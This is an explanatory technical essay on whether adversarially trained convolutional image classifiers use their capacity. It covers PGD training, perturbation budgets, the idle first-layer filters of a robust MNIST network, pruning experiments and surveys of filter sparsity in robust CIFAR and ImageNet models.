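# Do adversarially trained convolutional networks use their capacity?

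## What is adversarial training, and what would it mean to leave capacity unused?

Adversarial training trains image classifiers to resist deliberate tampering with their inputs. A classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, and ordinarily learns from unaltered labelled images. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm first alters each training image, within a fixed limit, to make the current network do as badly as possible on it. The network then learns from the altered image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a digit classifier this way with a fast one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead used a many-step search called projected gradient descent (PGD). Their version is still the usual starting point for work on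 robust networks.

Two findings in the 2017 paper are hard to reconcile. Mądry and colleagues reported that a network needs "significantly larger capacity" to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. But in an appendix, they inspected a robust network for handwritten digits and found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, leaving the other 29 idle.

The question is hard partly because researchers mean at least four different things by a network "using its capacity", and the answer can depend on which they mean. Defining the four precisely requires some terminology.

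### Filters, channels and the size of a network

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, small grids of weights that are often 3 × 3. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the operation: the filter slides across the image, and at each position the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The layer then adds a constant, the bias, and usually applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. For a greyscale image X and a filter F with bias b, the output at position (i, j) is

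$$Y_{i,j} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{u}\sum_{v} F_{u,v}\,X_{i+u-1,\,j+v-1} + b\Big).$$

The resulting grid of numbers is a feature map, or channel. A filter whose weights are all near zero is idle, because it gives almost the same output whatever the image contains.

Later layers receive many channels. To produce one output channel, a layer applies a separate filter to each input channel and sums the results, so the number of weights grows with the number of input channels times the number of output channels. A 3 × 3 layer with 16 input and 16 output channels has 2,304 weights. A layer ten times as wide, with 160 of each, has a hundred times as many weights, or 230,400.

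A network's width is the number of channels per layer, and its depth is the number of layers. Much of the research on robust networks uses wide residual networks (WRNs), which Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). The layers of a residual network are grouped into blocks, and each block computes a correction and adds it to its input. In a WRN for small images, the blocks are grouped into three stages, which work at resolutions of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8. The notation WRN-d-k means d layers and k times the standard number of channels, which gives the three stages 16k, 32k and 64k channels. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) gives the depth as six times the number of blocks per stage, plus four. WRN-28-10 therefore has four blocks per stage and widths of 160, 320 and 640. It has 36.5 million parameters.

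Width and depth add parameters at different rates. In the table of Zagoruyko and Komodakis, a 40-layer network grows from 0.6 million parameters to 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million as the width multiplier k goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. At k = 10, going from 16 to 22 to 28 layers adds 9.7 million each time. Capacity usually means this parameter count, which doesn't show where the parameters are or whether the network uses them. Zagoruyko and Komodakis worried that some parts of a network might contribute little. Each block's input passes straight through to its output, so nothing forces the training signal through the block's weights, and a few blocks may end up doing most of the useful computation. They were writing about ordinary training, so idle parts alone are not a sign of adversarial training.

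### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a carefully chosen change, too small to see, could switch a network's prediction on a test image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with an illustration in which a network recognises a panda in one picture but misses it in another that looks identical to a person.

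To turn this into a measurement one has to fix how much the attacker may change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark for robust classifiers, count a perturbation δ as successful if it belongs to a permitted set and the network's top-scoring class for x + δ is no longer the correct one. The permitted set normally contains every perturbation whose size, in a stated norm, is at most the perturbation budget ε. Four norms are in common use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed. They can rank the same two changes in opposite orders, as a 32 × 32 colour image with values between 0 and 1 shows:

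| Change to the image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 1,024 pixels |
| One colour value of one pixel moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 pixel |

For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, Croce and colleagues set budgets of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The first change in the table just fits the ℓ∞ budget but is more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The second just fits the ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. A claim of robustness therefore means almost nothing without a norm and a budget.

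Budgets also differ between datasets. The benchmark's ℓ∞ budget is 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 figure. The budget is meant to be small enough that an image's true label stays the same. They point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey.

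### The min-max objective and the PGD attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, and 𝒟 for the distribution of labelled images; 𝔼 denotes the average over that distribution. The loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. For each image, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ, within the budget ε, that produces the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts θ to lower the average of these worst-case losses. With ε = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

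Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size, so PGD approximates it. Writing xᵗ for the altered image after t steps, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function sgn keeps the direction and discards the size, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full step α. The projection Π then returns any value that has left the permitted region x + S to the nearest permitted one. (Mądry and colleagues print the gradient at the original image x. Taken literally, that would repeat the same direction at every step; Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it at the current point, as here.)

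For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Take one colour value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, and suppose that raising it always raises the loss. Its upper limit is 108, which the attack reaches in four steps, through 102, 104 and 106. The fifth step raises it to 110, projection puts it back at 108, and the same happens in the sixth and seventh steps. Other pixels may still be moving during these later steps. If the gradient for this value changed sign, the next step would lower it to 106. The result must also still be an image, so a value of 252 can rise only to 255.

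In practice the attack starts at a random point inside the budget. If the value in the example started at 92, the bottom of its range, seven steps would raise it only to 106, and it would need more steps to reach the top.

Each round of training runs this attack on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights on the altered images. With seven attack steps, each update needs seven extra forward and backward passes, so the method takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues justified the weight update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that for a sufficiently smooth loss, the gradient at the worst perturbation is also a gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, because ReLU has a kink at zero and PGD may stop at a perturbation that is only locally the worst. The loss on adversarial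 examples still fell steadily in their experiments.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and what an attack can prove

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation in the budget. Mądry and colleagues found that a wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training, but 3.5% under a twenty-step PGD attack. After adversarial training, the same architecture reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under that attack. Adversarial training made the network much more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points.

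The same adversarially trained network scored 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a different attack. Finding an adversarial example proves that the network fails on that image, but if an attack finds none, a better search might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Computing the true value is intractable in general, as Croce and colleagues explain, and mathematical certificates often give lower bounds that are far too low.

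Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. But other attacks might still succeed where PGD fails, however often it is restarted. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, now a standard test, from four attacks with fixed settings: two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

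AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of their MNIST model from 89.62% to 88.50%. Other defences lost much more. Accuracy dropped by more than ten points in 13 of 49 cases, and one CIFAR-10 model fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Some of these large drops are due to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead the attack. The smaller drops also matter when judging whether size helps, because a bigger network's lead of two or three points under plain PGD is no larger than the drop a better attack routinely causes.

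### Four meanings of using capacity

With these terms, the question of whether a robust network uses its capacity splits into four:

- (a) How many of its filters carry weights that differ from zero?
- (b) How much of the network can one remove after training without losing accuracy?
- (c) How large must a network be for adversarial training to succeed at all?
- (d) Do additional parameters raise robust accuracy?

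The count of 3 filters out of 32 is an answer to (a), for a single layer of one small network. The claim that robustness needs more capacity is about (c) and (d), so both can be true. It is still unclear whether the idle filters did something useful during training, and whether the count would be similar elsewhere. It apparently would not be similar on natural images. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) examined 71 public robust models and found their filters less sparse than those of ordinary models.

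Answering (a) does not answer (b) either. Two filters may both have large weights but compute nearly the same thing, so the network could do without one of them even though neither is idle. Researchers usually investigate (b) by pruning, which removes weights or whole filters, normally with further training to recover lost performance.

The clearest example of (b) and (c) diverging comes from Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*. Their smallest MNIST network had two filters in its first layer and four in its second. It reached 98.25% clean accuracy with ordinary training, but only 11.35% on both clean and attacked images with adversarial training, the score of a network that gives every digit the same label. They then adversarially trained a network four times as wide, pruning filters as training continued until it was the size of the small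 one. The pruned network scored 96.22% on clean images and 89.41% under PGD, about two points below its unpruned counterpart on each measure.

Six filters were thus enough for a robust digit classifier, but adversarial training from a random start almost never found one. Ye, Xu and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the initial weights, with ten random seeds each. Training made progress in only two cases, and accuracy was much worse than the pruned network's. Since the pruning happened during training, the experiment is not a pure test of (b). It does show that a network can need to be considerably larger to learn a task than to perform it afterwards.

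For (d), the common expectation is that bigger networks do better. Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, calls added capacity a known way to raise robustness, but notes that experiments on shrinking networks have produced contradictory results. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE*, argue that "capacity is not a one-dimensional concept" because depth, width, computation and the division of channels between stages can each matter separately from the total parameter count. They started with a small network and added channels during adversarial training until it had exactly the architecture of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer residual network. It reached 56.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD, against 51.70% for a ResNet-18 that had all its channels from the start. The whole gain cannot be credited to gradual growth, because the grown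 network also used a technique that stabilises the weights during training and the baseline did not. Both figures are also only upper bounds on robust accuracy, since they come from PGD. But if the gap survives a stronger attack, something other than the parameter count produced it, because both networks ended with the same number of parameters.

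## Why did a robust digit classifier use only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters?

Each of the three filters in use passes on the brightness of a single pixel if that brightness exceeds a threshold. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, and an attacker who may shift each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot turn black into white. Filters that combine several pixels are easier to disturb, which is probably why adversarial training shrank their weights to nearly zero. This explains the first layer fairly well, but that layer holds only a tiny part of the network's weights.

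### What the inspection found

The filters appeared in two robust networks that Madry and colleagues had trained for a public contest. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, released the weights of one network, kept those of the other secret until October 2017, and invited outsiders to fool the secret one. The two networks had the same architecture, training method and ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and differed only in their random starting weights. In an appendix to the 2017 paper, the team compared both with a third network trained on unaltered digits.

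Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only slightly, with the robust network in the paper scoring 98.8% and an ordinary one 99.2%. A one-step attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 6.4%, while the strongest attack in the paper left the robust network at 89.3%. Outsiders did little better in the contest, where their best attack, from August 2021, reduced the secret network's accuracy to 88.00%. After four years of attempts, the network appears hard to fool within its perturbation budget.

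The network, defined in *model.py* in the released code, has four layers of weights. The first is a convolution with 32 filters of 5 × 5, and the second is a convolution with 64 output channels. After each convolution, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 square. The third layer is fully connected and has 1,024 units, each with a separate weight for every incoming number. The output layer computes a score for each of the ten digits.

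In the ordinary network, no first-layer filter stood out. Mądry and colleagues found that each robust network used only three filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Sliding such a filter over an image multiplies every pixel by a constant. After the bias and the ReLU, the result is three copies of the digit, each cut off at a different brightness.

In the second layer of the robust networks, the weights covered a much wider range than in the ordinary network, though relatively few were large. Only the weights that apply to the three live channels mattered. This follows from the first-layer finding, and the team also verified it. The check was useful because an idle filter with a positive bias still outputs that bias at every position, and the biases in the released code start at 0.1. In the next layer, this constant acts like an additional bias.

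The output layer's weights looked much the same in all three networks, but its biases did not. A class bias is a constant added to one digit's score regardless of the image, so a digit with a low bias needs stronger evidence to be chosen. All ten biases start at 0.1, but in both robust networks they ended up far apart, in a similar pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially easy targets for an attacker and that training made the network predict them less readily. They call this explanation plausible but report no test of it.

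### How a threshold filter resists an attack

Call the single non-zero weight α, with α > 0, and write the bias as −β. For a pixel of brightness x the filter outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)=\max(0,\ \alpha x-\beta)=\alpha\,\max\!\Big(0,\ x-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\Big).$$

The output is zero until the brightness exceeds β/α, and above that it rises with slope α. An attacker with budget ε can raise the pixel to x + ε at most. The output therefore stays at zero under every permitted attack if

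$$x+\varepsilon\le\frac{\beta}{\alpha},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x\le\frac{\beta}{\alpha}-\varepsilon.$$

Mądry and colleagues give the limit of the safe region as β − ε, which is correct when α = 1 but not for other values. With α = 2, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, for example, their expression would put every pixel below 0.2 in the safe region, but no pixel is safe, because raising even a black pixel to 0.3 produces an output of 0.1.

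With α = 1, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, the filter treats dark, grey and bright pixels very differently:

| Pixel brightness | Output without attack | Lowest output under attack | Highest output under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The attacker can raise the dark pixel only to 0.4, which is still below the threshold, so the next layer's input doesn't change. The gradient through the filter is also zero there, so it can't show a gradient-based attack how to change that pixel. The white pixel's output can fall from 0.5 to 0.2, but it stays above zero, so it is still distinguishable from a black pixel's. The grey pixel is the most vulnerable, because the attacker can make it look either black or brighter than an attacked white pixel.

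MNIST has few grey pixels, and most of those lie along the edges of strokes. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses an idealised version with no grey, where every pixel is exactly −1 or +1. Each of the two classes has a template, one the negative of the other, and each pixel of an image matches its class's template with a probability somewhat above one half. An attacker who can change each pixel by less than 1 can never move one past zero, so a classifier that first replaces each value with its sign removes the attack. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, the same argument covers any change below 0.5.

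If every pixel is first rounded to black or white, a single training example can provably be enough to bring the robust error to 1%. Without rounding, a linear classifier needs many more examples, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels, and past a certain perturbation size no linear classifier is reliably robust however much data it has. Real digits are close enough to the data model used in the proof that rounding their pixels before classification gives ℓ∞ robustness similar to that of adversarial training.

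### Why the other weights shrank

That threshold filters work well does not yet explain why the network kept almost nothing else. Part of the answer is how much an attacker can disturb a filter with several weights. If every pixel beneath the filter can move by ε, the sum that the filter computes can move by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{u,v}|F_{u,v}|.$$

Every additional weight, positive or negative, therefore gives the attacker more influence. For example, a filter with weights 1 and −1 finds edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour. On a black-and-white image, it outputs 1 where a white pixel meets a black one in the right order, and 0 in flat areas. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can lower the white pixel to 0.7 and raise the black one to 0.3, which reduces the edge's output to 0.4. The same attacker can raise the output in a flat area to 0.3, leaving a gap of only 0.1. Under the same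 attack, a filter with a single weight of 1 still outputs at least 0.7 for white pixels and at most 0.3 for black ones, a gap of 0.4.

Schmidt and colleagues show that a linear classifier gets an image right under every attack only if its score for the correct class exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Adversarial training therefore acts like a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty per unit of weight is the same however small the weight is, so weights that contribute little go to zero. For a deep network this is only a rough guide, since later layers can amplify or cancel a disturbance. Still, the loss defined in *model.py* doesn't directly penalise large weights, and all 800 first-layer weights start at random values, so the attacks are the obvious candidate for what drove the unused filters' weights to zero.

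Results from a different training method support this account and suggest that idle filters are not peculiar to PGD. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) trained an MNIST network on a mathematical upper bound on the worst-case loss, with budgets up to 0.1, instead of using PGD. The filters in both convolutional layers came out very sparse, and some had only zero weights. Wong and Kolter attribute the sparsity to a term in their bound that adds up absolute values. On average, more than half of the first layer's outputs provably stayed at zero whatever the attacker did, as a threshold filter's output does for dark pixels.

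The penalty on weights explains why the live filters have one weight each. A network could still keep 32 such filters, but it would gain little from them. An MNIST image has a single greyscale channel, so two filters with one positive weight each can differ only in their threshold, their slope, and a shift of a pixel or two. Nearly all the pixels are black or white, so a few thresholds are enough to separate them, and 32 filters would mostly be copies of one another.

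Filters with one dominant weight can also arise without an attacker. *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with 90% of their pixels missing. Its first-layer filters had large values only at the centre, so the layer mostly passed on several rescaled copies of the image. The paper attributes this to adjacent pixels no longer being related, which made patterns across neighbours useless. An ℓ∞ attack with a large budget has a similar effect on the fine patterns in a digit. A filter with one dominant weight may therefore be more a sign that neighbouring pixels have become unreliable than a sign of robustness.

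### Building the filters in by hand

The threshold filters and uneven class biases arose from adversarial training alone. To test whether these features were enough to make a network robust, Mądry and colleagues built them into networks by hand and skipped the adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every image in the test set.

Schmidt and colleagues had more success. They took a similar small MNIST network and replaced its first layer with two fixed channels,

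$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\varepsilon)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-(1-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where ε is the training budget. The use of the second channel becomes clear if one subtracts it from the first. At ε = 0.3 the difference is 0 for every pixel between 0 and 0.3, and 0.4 for every pixel between 0.7 and 1. Black pixels under attack all fall in the lower range and white ones in the upper, so the subtraction removes the attack on both. One threshold filter protects only the dark pixels. The next layer needs just two weights to do the subtraction, and a network with three learned thresholds could do it too, although the inspection by Mądry and colleagues does not establish whether theirs did.

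To measure the benefit, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks with and without the fixed layer on random subsets of MNIST. Each subset was balanced across the ten digits and contained all the smaller subsets. They trained and tested with twenty-step PGD attacks, choosing a step size of 2.5ε/20 so that an attack could reach the edge of its budget within eight steps. For each subset size, they compared the best results over a range of training budgets. The networks with the fixed layer needed significantly fewer examples to reach good robust accuracy. With the layer's thresholds set at 0.1 and 0.9, even a network trained only on unaltered digits came close to the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1.

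That last result seems to contradict the failed attempt by Mądry and colleagues, who had also skipped adversarial training. The attack budget, ε, may explain the discrepancy. At ε = 0.1, the difference between the two channels ranges from 0 to 0.8, and an attacker can move it only between 0.3 and 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel. At ε = 0.3, the difference ranges from 0 to 0.4, and the attacker can move it across that whole range for the same pixel. Changes to grey pixels would then be enough to fool a network that had never trained against them. This is only a guess, because Mądry and colleagues do not state the budget or the design of their hand-built networks.

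Schmidt and colleagues point out that the original network could have learned the same filters, so fixing them "only decreases the capacity of the model". The first layer loses its 800 trainable weights, and the second layer needs 3,200 weights instead of 51,200 because it has two incoming channels instead of 32. For a network of the size that Mądry and colleagues used, the total reduction is about 1.5%. The network evidently needed less data because the fixed filters supplied some correct knowledge about the images that it would otherwise have had to learn. But a cut of 1.5% is weak evidence of how a much smaller network would do. The benefit was also specific to digits, as threshold filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take every brightness.

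### Does the pattern recur?

The original inspection covered two networks trained from different random starts, and each had three live filters. In the contest, a PGD attack computed on the public network reduced the secret network's accuracy to 97.79%, while a single run of PGD on the secret network reduced it to 92.52%. Most of the images that fooled one network therefore did not fool the other, so the networks must still differ in their thresholds or later layers.

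The closest replication is by Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. They trained the same architecture, again with a budget of 0.3, and reached 99.1% clean accuracy and 90.3% under ℓ∞ attacks. Many of the first-layer filters again had one non-zero weight, with the rest nearly zero, whereas networks trained against ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks had no such filters. Maini and colleagues report "many" of these filters without giving a count, so their work confirms the type of filter but not the number three.

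The number itself probably isn't significant. Maini and colleagues also trained networks against all three norms at once, and found that changing the attacks' step sizes could reduce the number of threshold filters. They found no consistent relation between the number of these filters and a network's performance.

*A Study on the Uncertainty of Convolutional Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a looser version of the pattern in LeNet, an early convolutional network for digits. When training alternated between clean and attacked images, most first-layer weights shrank, while a few stayed the same or grew. The same sometimes happened in the second layer, and the paper reports similar results on other datasets. It also proposes that a network will be robust if most of its convolutional weights are near zero and a few are large. This is doubtful, because Mądry and colleagues built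 networks by hand to try to get robustness from this kind of structure, and PGD defeated them completely.

*Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (2015) measured sparsity in outputs rather than weights. It used a simpler form of adversarial training on a digit classifier with two fully connected layers of 400 units, and the share of hidden units with an output of exactly zero rose from 39% to 61%. These units were not necessarily unused, since a unit that outputs zero for one image may be active for the next. But the result suggests that adversarial training made digit networks sparser well before PGD became the usual attack.

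### How much of the network was idle?

"Three filters out of 32" sounds like a network that is nine-tenths empty. The layer sizes in *model.py* give a different impression:

| Layer | Weights | Weights shown to be idle |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution (32 filters of 5 × 5) | 800 | 797 |
| Second convolution (32 channels in, 64 out) | 51,200 | 46,400 |
| Fully connected (3,136 inputs, 1,024 units) | 3,211,264 | not reported |
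| Output (1,024 inputs, 10 classes) | 10,240 | none reported |
| Total | 3,273,504 | 47,197 |

In the first layer, only the three non-zero weights have any effect. In the second, each of the 64 output channels has a 5 × 5 filter for each of the three live channels, so 4,800 weights can affect the output. The other 46,400 apply to channels that contain no information about the image. The inspection shows that about 91% of the convolutional weights are idle, but these are only 1.4% of all the weights in the network.

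The idle weights account for about 70% of the multiplications needed to classify a digit. This share is so large because the network applies each convolutional weight at every position in the image, 784 times in the first layer and 196 times in the second, but uses each fully connected weight only once. Removing the idle weights could therefore make the network much faster, though it would barely reduce the file size.

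Mądry and colleagues describe the network as small enough to inspect most of its parameters by eye. However, their findings cover only the two convolutions and the output layer, which together hold 1.9% of the weights. They report nothing about the fully connected layer, which holds the other 98% and could be fully used or largely idle. Each of the 64 second-layer channels feeds 50,176 weights in that layer, so finding a single idle channel would more than double the number of weights known to be idle.

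One way to test whether weights matter is to damage them. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) simulated hardware faults that force weights to zero in a different three-layer MNIST network. Adversarial training made the network less tolerant of these faults, whereas it should have made it more tolerant if it simply left more weights unused. The paper attributes this to the shape of the boundary between classes, and warns that results varied a lot from run to run. A network with many idle weights could still be this fragile, because it would depend heavily on the few active ones. In the network of Mądry and colleagues, setting a random 10% of the weights to zero would have a 27% chance of removing at least one of the three that the whole image passes through.

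A filter that is idle at the end of training may have been active earlier. All 32 filters began with random weights, and starting with so many may have made it more likely that a few would become useful threshold filters. That would be consistent with adversarial training failing on the digit network that started with two first-layer filters, although that network's other layers were also much smaller.

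## Do robust networks for natural images also leave filters idle?

Robust networks for photographs mostly do not leave filters idle. They have fewer near-zero filters than ordinary networks of the same design, and their remaining filters are more varied. The first layer is a partial exception. In networks for small photographs, adversarial training again produces many first-layer filters that read one pixel at a time, and idle filters seem to persist there. Most of the evidence comes from one survey of published weights, which can show how large and varied the filters are but not whether the network needs them.

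### Three measures for a layer of filters

For that survey, Gavrikov and Keuper collected 71 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboards, all built to withstand ℓ∞ attacks. The models cover 13 architectures and three datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Together they contain 615,863,744 filters of size 3 × 3. For comparison, Gavrikov and Keuper trained an ordinary network of each architecture. Their own training gave poor results on ImageNet, so they used published ordinary models for that dataset.

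A WRN-34-10, one of the architectures in the survey, has about 5.1 million filters, counting one for each pair of input and output channels. Only 48 are in the first layer, which has three input channels for colour and 16 output channels, while about three quarters are in the last stage. An average over the whole network therefore reveals almost nothing about its first layer.

The first measure, sparsity, is the share of idle filters in a layer. A filter F counts as sparse if its largest weight is at most 1% of the largest weight in the layer W. With n filters in the layer,

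$$S=\frac{\#\{F:\ \max|F|\le \max|W|/100\}}{n}.$$

The first layer of the robust MNIST network, with 29 of its 32 filters idle, would be about 91% sparse. A threshold filter with one large weight is not sparse by this definition, even if all its other weights are zero. The cutoff is also relative, so shrinking every weight in a layer by the same factor leaves S unchanged, and one unusually large weight can make many others count as idle.

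Variance entropy measures how varied the remaining filters are. Each filter is a list of nine numbers, and principal component analysis finds nine basis vectors, or patterns, from which one can rebuild every filter. If the i-th pattern accounts for a share âᵢ of the variance among the filters, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{9}\hat a_i\log_{10}\hat a_i .$$

It is 0 if the filters vary along only one pattern, and reaches its maximum of log₁₀ 9 ≈ 0.954 if all nine patterns matter equally. (Gavrikov and Keuper omit the minus sign in this paper but include it in their earlier and larger survey, *CNN Filter DB* (2022).) Layers of random, untrained filters come close to the maximum, so Gavrikov and Keuper treat values near either end as a sign of degeneration.

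Orthogonality measures redundancy between output channels. All the filters that feed one output channel form a filterbank. If one scales each filterbank to length 1 and stacks the c filterbanks of a layer as the rows of a matrix W, then

$$O=1-\frac{\lVert WW^{\top}-I\rVert_1}{c\,(c-1)} .$$

The off-diagonal entries of WWᵀ are the cosines of the angles between filterbanks, so O is one minus their average absolute value. O is 0 when all filterbanks are parallel and produce the same feature map at different scales, and 1 when they are all at right angles. Random filterbanks also score high. With 27 weights, as in a first layer for colour images, they would score about 0.85, and with 5,760 weights, as in the last stage of a WRN-34-10, about 0.99. Some of any rise in O with depth therefore comes from the longer filterbanks, but this does not affect comparisons between two networks at the same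 layer.

### What the comparison found

The robust models looked less wasteful on all three measures. They had fewer sparse filters at nearly every depth, and their sparsity varied less from model to model. Entropy fell towards the end of both kinds of network, but later and less steeply in the robust ones. Orthogonality kept rising with depth in robust models until the last tenth of the layers, whereas in ordinary models it eventually began to fall. Gavrikov and Keuper also looked at the last-layer filters of an ordinary and a robust WRN-34-10. Most of the ordinary model's filters resembled a slight blur, while the robust model's had more structure.

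Robust filters are also more varied than ordinary ones when the filters of all networks of each kind are pooled. A single basis vector accounts for 67% of the variance among ordinary filters, but 39% among robust ones in the published version of Gavrikov and Keuper's paper. Applying the entropy formula to the nine published shares gives about 0.52 for ordinary filters and 0.75 for robust ones.

To compare filter shapes, Gavrikov and Keuper described every filter by its nine coefficients on a common set of basis vectors. For each basis vector i, they compared the distribution Pᵢ of the coefficients in robust models with the distribution Qᵢ in ordinary ones, and weighted the result by the share of variance wᵢ:

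$$D=\sum_i w_i\sum_x\big(P_i(x)-Q_i(x)\big)\log\frac{P_i(x)}{Q_i(x)}.$$

This divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. It shrank sharply from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet:

| Dataset | 3 × 3 filters per model (millions) | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, robust | Robust accuracy | Divergence D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1 | 92.2% | 86.9% | 56.7% | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.3 | 72.7% | 62.2% | 29.0% | 0.16 |
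| ImageNet | 2.0 | 78.5% | 60.7% | 30.8% | 0.01 |

For *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper retrained networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, and measured how much the filters diverged between runs. The divergence stayed below 0.00053 for a small residual network and below 0.026 for MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones. The comparison is rough because the two surveys prepared the filters slightly differently, but the CIFAR values are far larger than chance would produce, while the ImageNet value is no larger than a change of seed can cause.

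Gavrikov and Keuper removed the sparse filters before computing D and rescaled the rest, so D compares only the shapes of the remaining filters. Two networks with a low D between them can still have different numbers of idle filters.

### The first layer is different

Gavrikov and Keuper find that robust models have low sparsity except in their first layers and, for the CIFAR-10 models, their deepest layers. They chart sparsity by depth but give no percentages for these exceptions in the text. The idle filters of the MNIST network are also in the first layer. The deepest layers matter more for capacity because they hold most of a wide residual network's filters. "Less sparse" therefore fairly describes the middle layers of these networks, but is doubtful for the first and deepest layers. Other researchers could calculate the sparsity of each layer, since Gavrikov and Keuper released all the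 filters, with details of each model, as *CNN-Filter-DB-Robust* (2022).

The shapes of the first-layer filters changed too. In an ordinary network for photographs, these filters are varied and typically include edge detectors and blobs of colour. In almost all the robust models, Gavrikov and Keuper found many first-layer filters that only compute a weighted sum of the three colour channels at one pixel. The difference between robust and ordinary models was much larger in this layer than in those just after it, and it vanished when the calculation included the second layer.

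They suggest that these filters act as thresholds, like those for MNIST. With weights a, b and c for the red, green and blue values and a threshold β, the output is

$$\max(0,\ aR+bG+cB-\beta).$$

An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can change the weighted sum by at most ε(|a| + |b| + |c|). With all three weights at 1/3 and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, that is about 0.03. If β = 0.5, a grey pixel of brightness 0.3 gives an output of 0 under every permitted attack. A pixel of brightness 0.8 gives 0.3 without an attack, and the attacker can move that output to between about 0.27 and 0.33. The filter removes the perturbation in dark areas and passes it on in full in bright ones. A filter with negative weights would do the reverse.

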